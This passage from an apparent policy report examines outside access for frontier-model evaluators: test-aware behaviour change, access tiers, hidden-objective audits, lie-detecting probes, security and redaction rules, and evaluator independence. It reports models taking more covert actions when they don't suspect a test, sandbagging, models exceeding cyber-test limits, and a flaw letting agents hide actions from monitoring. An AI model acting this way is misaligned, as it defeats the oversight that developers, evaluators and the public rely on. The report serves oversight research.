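The calculation gives the wrong answer if the model behaves differently under test. Suppose it fails on 1 in 100 real requests but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Its failure rate during testing is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. A tester who sends 3,000 queries will probably see no failures and conclude that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, when the rate on real requests is ten times higher. Sending more queries would only give her a more precise estimate of the failure rate during testing. If the model recognised every test, she would never see a failure.

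Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) presents evidence that models change their behaviour in this way. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test raised the rate at which it took covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send prompts and read replies could not have run this experiment.

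Anthropic analysed the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unwritten suspicion of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written suspicion. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have at least the model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and relevant tools. If a developer alters activations in its own tests to make the model less suspicious, evaluators should be able to do the same. More generally, outsiders should get the same kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This equal-access rule seems the most practical of Apollo's recommendations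 because regulators would not have to keep a list of techniques up to date.

Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it has a professional interest in better access. Much of its evidence comes from Anthropic's work on Anthropic's own models. That work shows that white-box methods find things, but not that the developer would have missed them. Suppressing one internal representation could also change more than the model's suspicion, so a rise in misbehaviour might be partly a side effect. Still, no number of ordinary prompts would solve the problem Apollo describes, and its argument for white-box access is limited to evaluations of deception and loss of control.

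### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers need a common way to describe the access an evaluation had. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can conclude | When it might suit |
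|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, raw reasoning, copies from different stages of training, a version without refusals, and filters that can be switched off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the company's statements about its own tests, and details of safeguards | Basic assurance that the model has no obvious weaknesses | A minor update or a low-risk new model |
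| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | Settings for the model's tools, and a detailed description of the company's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the model's abilities and of how its safeguards hold up under targeted attack | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies, and full access to filters | A breakdown of the training data, the design of the software around the model, and full internal test reports and transcripts | Probably the most accurate estimate of what the model can do, and whether the company's reported results are right | A major jump in ability, especially if the release decision depends on the result |

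AL1 would probably have been enough to correct the model's score of 21 out of 50 in the hypothetical cyber test. It would have given an evaluator a version of the model that didn't refuse, and the specified 20 business days would have left her time to build better tools. But she would have needed the transcripts in AL3 to learn that the company had allowed the model only one attempt at each task.

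Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. Writing in January 2026, they believed no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. OpenAI's November agreement with Goodfire, which covers model internals, suggests this is changing.

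The levels are a useful vocabulary, but they come from the literature, company practice and discussions with experts, not from experiments that compared them. They also combine kinds of access that an evaluator may want separately. An evaluator checking a company's claims about its tests, for example, may need the full transcripts but no access to activations. The scheme allows for this by letting companies mix levels.

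They also argue that different kinds of access don't appear to substitute for one another. A backdoor may be very hard to find with prompts alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. But they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation. For example, an evaluator who can see output probabilities needs fewer samples to get a statistically reliable result.

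### A game with a hidden objective

One way to compare kinds of access is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams look for a model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an ordinary interface did not.

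Such a game is useful because the organisers know the right answer, which nobody does in a real audit. The result supports the case for deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of that access mattered, because the successful team had both the weights and the data. If the data alone would be enough, a developer could let auditors search it without sharing the weights. The teams may also have differed in skill. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has since applied the format to deliberate underperformance.

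### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues examined how far an auditor can make up for a lack of access with more queries or more computing power. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor, training it on cases with known answers and testing it on new ones. They varied the probe's access to the model, its number of queries and its size. If two combinations of these resources give equally good results, an auditor can trade one for the other.

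They tried this on three tasks. In the table, a "classifier" is a small model that sorts inputs into two classes.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are a model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real response, or its response to a different input? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 classifiers | 1,500 classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
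| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Computing power (size of the probe) | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Average error in the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated response) a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUROC of 1.

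**Fairness.** If a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 0.15. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends on the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

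**Manipulation.** Here a dishonest developer answers a query about one applicant with the model's decision on another. Probes given only the final decision scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the model's raw score, which shows how strongly it favoured its decision, raised the probes' scores by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. When probes had access to more than the decision, additional queries helped up to about 100 per model.

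How much access the auditor needed also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, the substitute response came from an input on which the model was about equally confident. In an easier version, it came from the most similar input that had received the opposite decision. The model was unusually uncertain about those inputs, so the auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

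**Lies.** The researchers used Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies from language models. They trained the probes on cases where a model was told either to tell the truth or to deceive. For example, Llama correctly called Bishkek the capital of Kyrgyzstan when told to be truthful, but called it a type of Kyrgyz food when told to deceive. The researchers gave the probes the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

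Access to a single hidden layer, the one nearest the output, helped most, raising the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The next table gives the average results for the largest probes.

| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | Text and word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer as well, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer as well, 3,000 transcripts |
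|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

On Mistral, more data made up for less access. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer did better than one with a hidden layer and 100 transcripts, and about as well as one with a hidden layer and 180. On Gemma, the extra data roughly offset the missing layer. On Qwen, 30 times as much data did not come close to making up for it. A regulator who based an access rule on Mistral would therefore require too little access for Qwen. On every model, the best results required both a hidden layer and more data.

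### Lies of a new kind

These scores look good enough for practical use, but the probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds.

One of the new kinds matters a good deal for tests of dangerous abilities because it closely resembles sandbagging. A user who says he wants to build a biological weapon asks a multiple-choice question, and the model deliberately picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. With full access, the probes scored 0.74 on Qwen, but only 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing. Given only the text and word probabilities, they did slightly better on Llama (0.57) and Mistral (0.56).

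Once the probes could see hidden layers, more training data also made them slightly worse, on average, at detecting new lies. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra information lets a probe learn the peculiarities of one kind of lie. It may, for example, detect that a model has instructions to deceive rather than that it is lying. A probe trained to detect whether a model suspects a test could fail in the same way. White-box access gives evaluators more information, but a tool that works on known examples may still miss the deception they are looking for.

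### How far the experiments apply to frontier models

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation experiments take five numbers as input and have three small hidden layers. Nobody knows whether the same trade-offs hold for a frontier model that spends hours on a task. The lie detection experiment used four language models, but tested them on benchmark questions with short replies. All four are open models and much less capable than the best closed ones.

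The researchers also trained the probes on responses already labelled as honest or dishonest, whereas an auditor of a new model may have no confirmed lies to learn from. But a human auditor can ask follow-up questions about a suspicious answer, which the probes could not do. Goyal and colleagues treat their scores as lower bounds because better methods might achieve more with the same resources.

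Some of the findings may depend on how the researchers built the probes. Access to deeper layers seemed to help with Mistral, but the main probes received only a compressed version of each layer. A simple statistical model given the uncompressed layers scored 0.994 on Mistral with one hidden layer and 0.997 with all six, so the deeper layers may mostly have restored information that compression had removed.

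In these experiments, "computing power" means the size of the probe, not how long the audited model may work on a task. AISI found that letting a model work longer can change the result of a cyber test, so the finding that computing power added little to lie detection is no reason to give evaluators of AI agents a small computing budget.

The experiments also left out fine-tuning, training data and internal documents, and none of them tested for dangerous capabilities. They suggest that no single access rule suits every audit. Auditors need much more access to detect manipulation, such as a developer swapping responses, than to assess fairness, so a single rule would either give fairness auditors more than they need or leave other auditors with too little.

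The final table lists the least access with which an evaluator could plausibly answer some common questions, given enough time. It counts raw reasoning as grey-box access, although AL1 includes it.

| Question | Least access | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can a user get dangerous help from the released model? | Black-box | One success settles it, but clean results only limit the failure rate for the kinds of request tested. |
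| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Black-box, with enough queries | The cause of the difference |
| What could the model do if it didn't refuse? | Black-box access to a version without refusals | Whether fine-tuning or better tools would reveal more |
| Did the model fail a task or hold back? | Grey-box, with the raw reasoning | Whether the model left its reasons unwritten |
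| Did the developer report the model's real outputs? | Grey-box for careless cheating; white-box for careful cheating | Whether results from small classifiers apply to frontier models |
| Would the model behave differently if it didn't suspect a test? | An interface for editing its reasoning or altering its activations | Whether the change affected more than the suspicion |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | White-box, preferably with the training data | Whether a failed search means that there is nothing to find |
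| Did training reward the misbehaviour? | Outside-the-box, with training data and code | Whether the model learned what the training rewarded |
| Did the developer run its tests as it claims? | Outside-the-box, with test logs and internal results | Whether the developer supplied all the records |

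## What access risks for trade secrets and security

An evaluator who can examine a model's weights, training data and internal logs has access to most of what makes a frontier developer valuable. Developers reasonably worry about this, and some of the losses they fear would also harm the public.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these losses in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They held three workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, from AI companies, evaluators, government, civil society and cybersecurity. They accept that some of the threats are hypothetical, and leave out open models and tests by regulators. Google supported the project.

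### What a developer could lose

Stolen weights would be the most serious loss. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer could never take the copy back. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

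Training methods are worth stealing too, because a rival that learns how a company chose its data or taught its model to reason can skip months of failed experiments. RUSI gives the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software behind Google's AI supercomputers. Although that case involved an insider, an evaluator who spends months at a developer could learn similar things.

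A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. DeepSeek would have needed only the ordinary paid service, so giving evaluators access adds little to this risk once a model is public. It adds more if they can see a model's raw reasoning or query an unreleased model.

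Some losses from outside access fall mainly on people other than the developer. A report that explains exactly how a safeguard fails also shows readers how to defeat it. Records of how people use a model can contain private conversations or a client's source code, and an evaluator looking for misbehaviour may have to read them.

Spies might also find it easier to attack an evaluator than a developer. A small nonprofit that works with several companies could hold secrets from all of them and have weaker defences than any of them. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift, a trusted outside chatbot, and used them to take large volumes of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their Salesforce systems.

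This conflicts with the open letter on embedding, which asks each developer to host more than one evaluator. If each of five organisations had a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 10%. Keeping all sensitive material on the developer's own systems would avoid much of that increase, but it has drawbacks for the evaluators.

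### How the risk varies with the access

The RUSI paper rates how much each type of access contributes to each kind of loss. The table gives its ratings for the losses that matter most to the choice of access. A dash means the paper identified no risk of that kind.

| Access to | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of its methods | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
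| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | – | High |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the loss and that an attack would be much harder without it, but not that the loss is likely. Reading a model's internals would be rated "high" for theft even if the evaluator were honest and the room well guarded. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want data from real evaluations to refine them.

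They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, because an attacker could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. They recommend that evaluators who fine-tune a model to find hidden abilities work on an isolated copy, which the company can delete afterwards. This should remove most of the danger to users, but the company still has to stop anyone from taking the copy.

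The ratings also suggest that companies could share test results more readily than weights. An evaluator checking whether a company ran its tests as claimed needs the test transcripts, which nobody can turn into a copy of the model. The transcripts still need protection because they can reveal weaknesses the company has not fixed.

### What the protections cost the evaluator

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (GPAI means general-purpose AI), Tlaie and Farrell (2025) recommend several layers of protection, including secure hardware, supervised visits and confidentiality agreements. They preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible in March 2025. Small on-site evaluations have since proved possible. When researchers from METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that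 "never left the premises", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

Company machines make it hard to copy files, but an evaluator may not be able to install her own software on them, and the company can see what she opens. The RUSI paper recommends that developers and evaluators log sessions and review the logs. This would help to catch a thief, but the company could also learn what an honest evaluator suspects before she has gathered her evidence. A neutral party could hold the logs and release them only if somebody suspected a leak. Escorting evaluators creates a similar problem, because an employee is unlikely to raise a complaint in front of the escort.

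A secure enclave would let an evaluator test a model without being able to copy it. The company loads encrypted weights into a protected part of a chip, and the evaluator sends in a test. The hardware runs the test, signs a record of which model and code it used, and releases only the kinds of results both sides agreed on.

Enclaves and similar limits protect weights much better than they protect ideas. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the enclave releases at most 10 megabytes of results a day, smuggling out the weights would take 100,000 days, or about 270 years. A written account of a training method might fill only 50 kilobytes, and an evaluator who has read it can remember the main idea after she leaves.

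An enclave gives the evaluator less flexibility. She has to specify her tests in advance, but a good investigation often changes direction when something unexpected turns up. She also needs proof that the enclave holds the model the company actually uses, since a dishonest company could load a safer one. Tlaie and Farrell therefore list verification of a test's inputs and outputs as well as their privacy.

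Differential privacy, which both papers recommend, protects the people in a dataset by adding random noise to the results. The noise has little effect on common patterns but can badly distort rare ones. If ten conversations in a million show a model hiding its mistakes, noise that typically shifts the count by ten could make the problem seem to disappear or look twice as large. Evaluators of frontier models often look for such rare events, so they may do better to read a sample of conversations from which the company has removed names and other identifying details.

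Companies can also grant access in stages, starting with a little and adding more when the evaluator shows she needs it. This limits what any one person can leak, but it takes time, and the evaluator has to justify requests for records she has never seen. In a six-week assessment, three successive requests that each took a week to approve would use up half the time.

Vetting reduces the risk of admitting a spy, but a developer that does its own vetting can also turn away its critics. Tlaie and Farrell suggest having national authorities certify evaluators. If certification also covered personal security checks, developers would have less excuse to reject evaluators on security grounds.

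### OpenAI's November protocol

OpenAI's protocol for its four embedded pilots combines several of these protections, including a secure on-site environment, cool-off periods, and disclosure periods before publication. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI developed the protocol with input from the evaluators and describes it as balancing deep access with security, confidentiality and independence.

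The on-site environment mainly guards against the loss of files, including weights. A disclosure period gives the company time to fix a weakness before attackers can read about it. Scope limits reduce how much of OpenAI's research an evaluator sees. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo must also send any follow-up about confidential information through the company.

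That last rule probably does more to protect secrets than to help the assessment. If Apollo finds an unexplained change in a training record, it may not be able to go directly to the engineer who made it. OpenAI would learn of the question first and could choose who answers it and how. Letting Apollo question a short list of engineers without notice would remove some of this control, and the same confidentiality rules would still bind those engineers.

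Cool-off periods address the risk that people will use confidential knowledge they remember from a sensitive job in their later work. They generally bar someone from conflicting work, such as joining a rival developer, for a time after the job ends. A similar bar on joining the company just assessed would protect the evaluator's independence.

The effect of a cool-off period depends on what counts as conflicting work. A ban on taking a job at Google would have almost no effect on Apollo, but a ban on testing Google's models would be much more serious, because Apollo tests models for several of the leading developers. If the ban lasted six months, Apollo's six people would do 24 person-months of work for OpenAI and then spend 36 person-months unable to work on a rival's models. Few people can do this work, so a broad cool-off rule at each developer could leave the others short of evaluators.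 A rule that covered only jobs at rivals would protect most of the same secrets, since an evaluator testing Google's models has no reason to tell Google how OpenAI trains its models.

### Evidence of leaks

The clearest known leak through outside researchers happened in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. The case is a strong argument against sending weights to outsiders, but a much weaker one against letting them work in a supervised room or through an interface, because neither requires the company to hand over a copy.

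In a second case, an Anthropic contractor left open a folder with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's AI, according to a Business Insider report cited in the RUSI paper. There was no evidence that anyone had misused the contents. The contractor was helping to build the model, and developers already trust many outsiders with sensitive material for business reasons.

thezvi describes a dispute closer to embedded evaluation. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had worked closely on METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI apparently dismissed them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The newsletter takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, the people accused were employees, and the allegation does not show that a rival learned anything. The newsletter's concern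 is that the dismissals may make other staff more cautious with evaluators.

These cases show neither that evaluators are a major source of leaks nor that they are safe. Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose few incidents and that no comprehensive system exists for reporting them. A developer and an evaluator would both have reasons to keep a leak quiet. Very few outsiders have had deep access so far, so a good record would be only weak evidence about what would happen if dozens did.

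### When models escape the test

The best-documented harm from testing in 2026 was to other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed in August that models had gone beyond the limits of cyber evaluations run by outside partners. In one of these evaluations, run by the UK institute AISI, agents with live internet access acted against a real open-source project. AISI started the test on 25 July and told OpenAI about the problem on 3 August.

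OpenAI's own staff had run the test that ended in the Hugging Face breach earlier that month. A developer and a government institute had therefore each failed to contain a test, so the incidents are no reason to trust one more than the other. They suggest that a strong model will find gaps in a test environment that its builders overlooked. Telling a model which targets are in scope does not reliably contain it, so testers need technical limits that hold even if the model ignores its instructions.

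OpenAI's planned improvements include better monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and clearer rules on whom to notify. Notification matters because AISI messaged OpenAI nine days after starting its test, though the trouble may have begun later. Testing a model without internet access is safer but can't reveal everything it could do with a connection, so evaluators may need to build convincing copies of outside services, which few small organisations can afford alone. OpenAI said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on safer practices.

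The RUSI framework offers limited help here. It was published in May, two months before these incidents, and concentrates on people who exploit access or make mistakes with it. It acknowledges that a model might misbehave on its own, but mostly leaves that danger out. Some of its remedies still apply, including isolated test environments, credentials that expire automatically and duties to report incidents. A revised version should also cover what a model could do with the access its testers give it.

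### What the law lets companies redact

Redaction is supposed to let the public read an evaluator's conclusions without learning the company's secrets. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act allow redaction on similar grounds. The FRONTIER Act has separate rules for what developers publish themselves, including the annual compliance audit, and for reports by independent verification organisations (IVOs).

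| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, developers' publications | FRONTIER Act, IVO reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a redaction may protect | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security; compliance with other laws | The same, plus the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, personal privacy |
| Must the company explain it? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes | Yes |
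| What happens to the full text | The company keeps it for five years | The company keeps it for five years and sends a copy to the Under Secretary | The IVO sends it to the Under Secretary; the attorney general can ask for it |
| Can anyone challenge the redaction? | No special procedure | No special procedure | Yes, certain officials can |

"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is the phrase most open to abuse. Alder, the invented developer from the earlier example, might learn from its IVO that its monitoring system had missed 40 of 100 attempts to disable it. That figure describes a risk-prevention mechanism, and Alder could argue that publishing it would encourage attackers. If the redaction stood, readers would see a note that Alder had withheld details of a safeguard, and the note would be much the same whether the system had missed 40 attempts or one.

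The bill makes it hard to hide the figure from the government, because the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security gets the IVO's full report when Alder does. Hiding it from the public would be easier, because the bill exempts the full report from freedom of information requests. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can request a review of an overbroad redaction, but the IVO and members of the public cannot. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide.

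The bill allows redactions in an IVO's report only as far as is "reasonably necessary". On a strict reading, Alder could redact how the attempts succeeded but would have to publish how many did, since an attacker gains much less from the number than from the method. The Under Secretary could reduce disputes by stating this in a regulation, because the bill allows rules on how companies must justify redactions.

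Contracts can also address the problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", as thezvi quotes Apollo. The word "simply" weakens this limit, because evidence that a safeguard fails is usually both embarrassing and useful to attackers, so OpenAI could nearly always give another reason for redacting it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also quotes "technical infeasibility" as one of OpenAI's grounds for withholding information from Apollo. That ground protects no secret, and whether it applies may depend on how much effort OpenAI puts into making a record available.

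OpenAI has allowed some unfavorable findings to be published. The public summary of METR and Redwood's summer review disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. It also described a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions, as Reuters reported. But the evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had removed, so readers cannot tell whether the worst findings are in the summary or in the pages that only OpenAI received.

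## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

Redaction is only one way a company can influence an outside evaluation. The company also usually chooses the evaluator, sometimes pays for the work, and decides whether to invite the same people back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

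The influence need not involve dishonesty. An evaluator has to decide which finding to put first and how firmly to word a doubtful one, and someone who hopes to work with the company again may favour it in these decisions without noticing. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face breach in response to OpenAI's comments. Some of that was probably ordinary good editing, but readers can't tell how much.

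### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control, though one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

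The companies were concerned about trade secrets. According to one of the sources, they also discussed having employees watch embedded teams work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such an exclusivity rule would protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on their host company.

Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

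Anthropic's rule for newcomers has a practical basis, since a new firm is more likely to misread the evidence or reveal a secret by accident. But Anthropic would need only a right to comment to correct a misreading, and a right to approve also lets it block correct findings. The rule also gives the most freedom to evaluators Anthropic has already chosen to work with again.

OpenAI's reply matches the terms it gave Apollo and Transluce in November, which let them explain how redactions affect their conclusions. But in the earlier review of its monitoring system, the terms did not let METR and Redwood independently disclose redactions. That review began in July, so OpenAI may have changed its practice by November.

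Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are routine in technology contracts, but here the confidential information may be the evaluation's main finding, such as how often an unreleased model tries to disable its monitoring.

It also matters who approves the published text. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR could therefore refuse a change of emphasis that Anthropic wanted, whereas OpenAI could have withheld publication until METR made a change it wanted.

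### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators rely on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

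Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces OpenAI's account that a thorough investigation found the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. It did not say what information they had mishandled.

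Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes OpenAI actually dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

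Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers also wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang complained about the effect on colleagues, who she thinks will conclude that they could be next if they work closely with outsiders.

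The published evidence is not enough for outsiders to decide between these accounts. Even a careful researcher might have shared something that OpenAI had good reason to protect, and a company may have legal reasons to keep its evidence private. The researchers have an obvious interest in an account that clears them. Balesni invited OpenAI to put specific concerns to the three directly. OpenAI could also let someone neutral examine the evidence in confidence and say whether it supports the dismissals.

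The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify pulling back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the next month, although for narrower work than METR had proposed. The effect on other staff is harder to observe. In a post quoted by CNBC (2026), Balesni said that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If OpenAI published a rule on what staff may tell an evaluator, honest employees would no longer have to guess what is allowed.

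### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty is to red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

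Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's contribution. It justified this by the urgency of the work, acknowledged that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

The two companies had already announced a joint business group in December 2025, built around Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them, according to Anthropic. Accenture therefore makes money by helping clients adopt Claude. If Faculty found that Claude concealed its mistakes from users, the report could reduce sales in another part of Accenture.

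The open letter on embedding, published the same day as the announcement, asks that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier companies. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition. Accountancy had a similar problem, and since 2002 American law has barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

Accenture's size still counts in its favor, because losing one client would hurt it much less than losing its main source of access would hurt a small nonprofit. It also has a deal with OpenAI, announced a week before the one with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). The OpenAI deal makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives it an interest in a rival's sales.

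In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator under the policy it described to Reuters, Anthropic will be able to approve the reports it pays for. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports. Publishing the contract would be the easiest way to earn that trust.

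### Who pays the nonprofits

METR accepts no payment for its assessments and raises money from donors instead. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands.

Other evaluators have grown too. Vals AI, a company that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, has almost quadrupled its staff this year, to about 30, according to CNBC. In August it announced that it had raised $40 million. Because it has investors, it needs customers in a way that METR does not.

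METR does take free access and tokens (the units in which developers charge for model use) from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. The sums seem fairly small. The $400,000 worth of model use in the Hugging Face investigation equals about 3% of METR's 2024 contributions. Dependence on access is probably more serious, because a donor could pay for lost tokens but couldn't give METR permission to examine an unreleased model.

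Relying on donors also raises questions about who they are. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That answers a charge of direct payment, but it doesn't rule out funding from Anthropic's investors.

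### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to write common rules for these conflicts. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

AEF-1 requires that the developer not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. This is looser than a ban on payment, because a developer can pay an evaluator without controlling it. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

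On publication, AEF-1 relies mainly on disclosure of the evaluator's terms of work. METR's Frontier Risk Report, for example, came with a completed checklist. Such a checklist shows readers whether an evaluator discloses a conflict of interest, but only if it covers that kind of conflict.

### Bak-Coleman's critique

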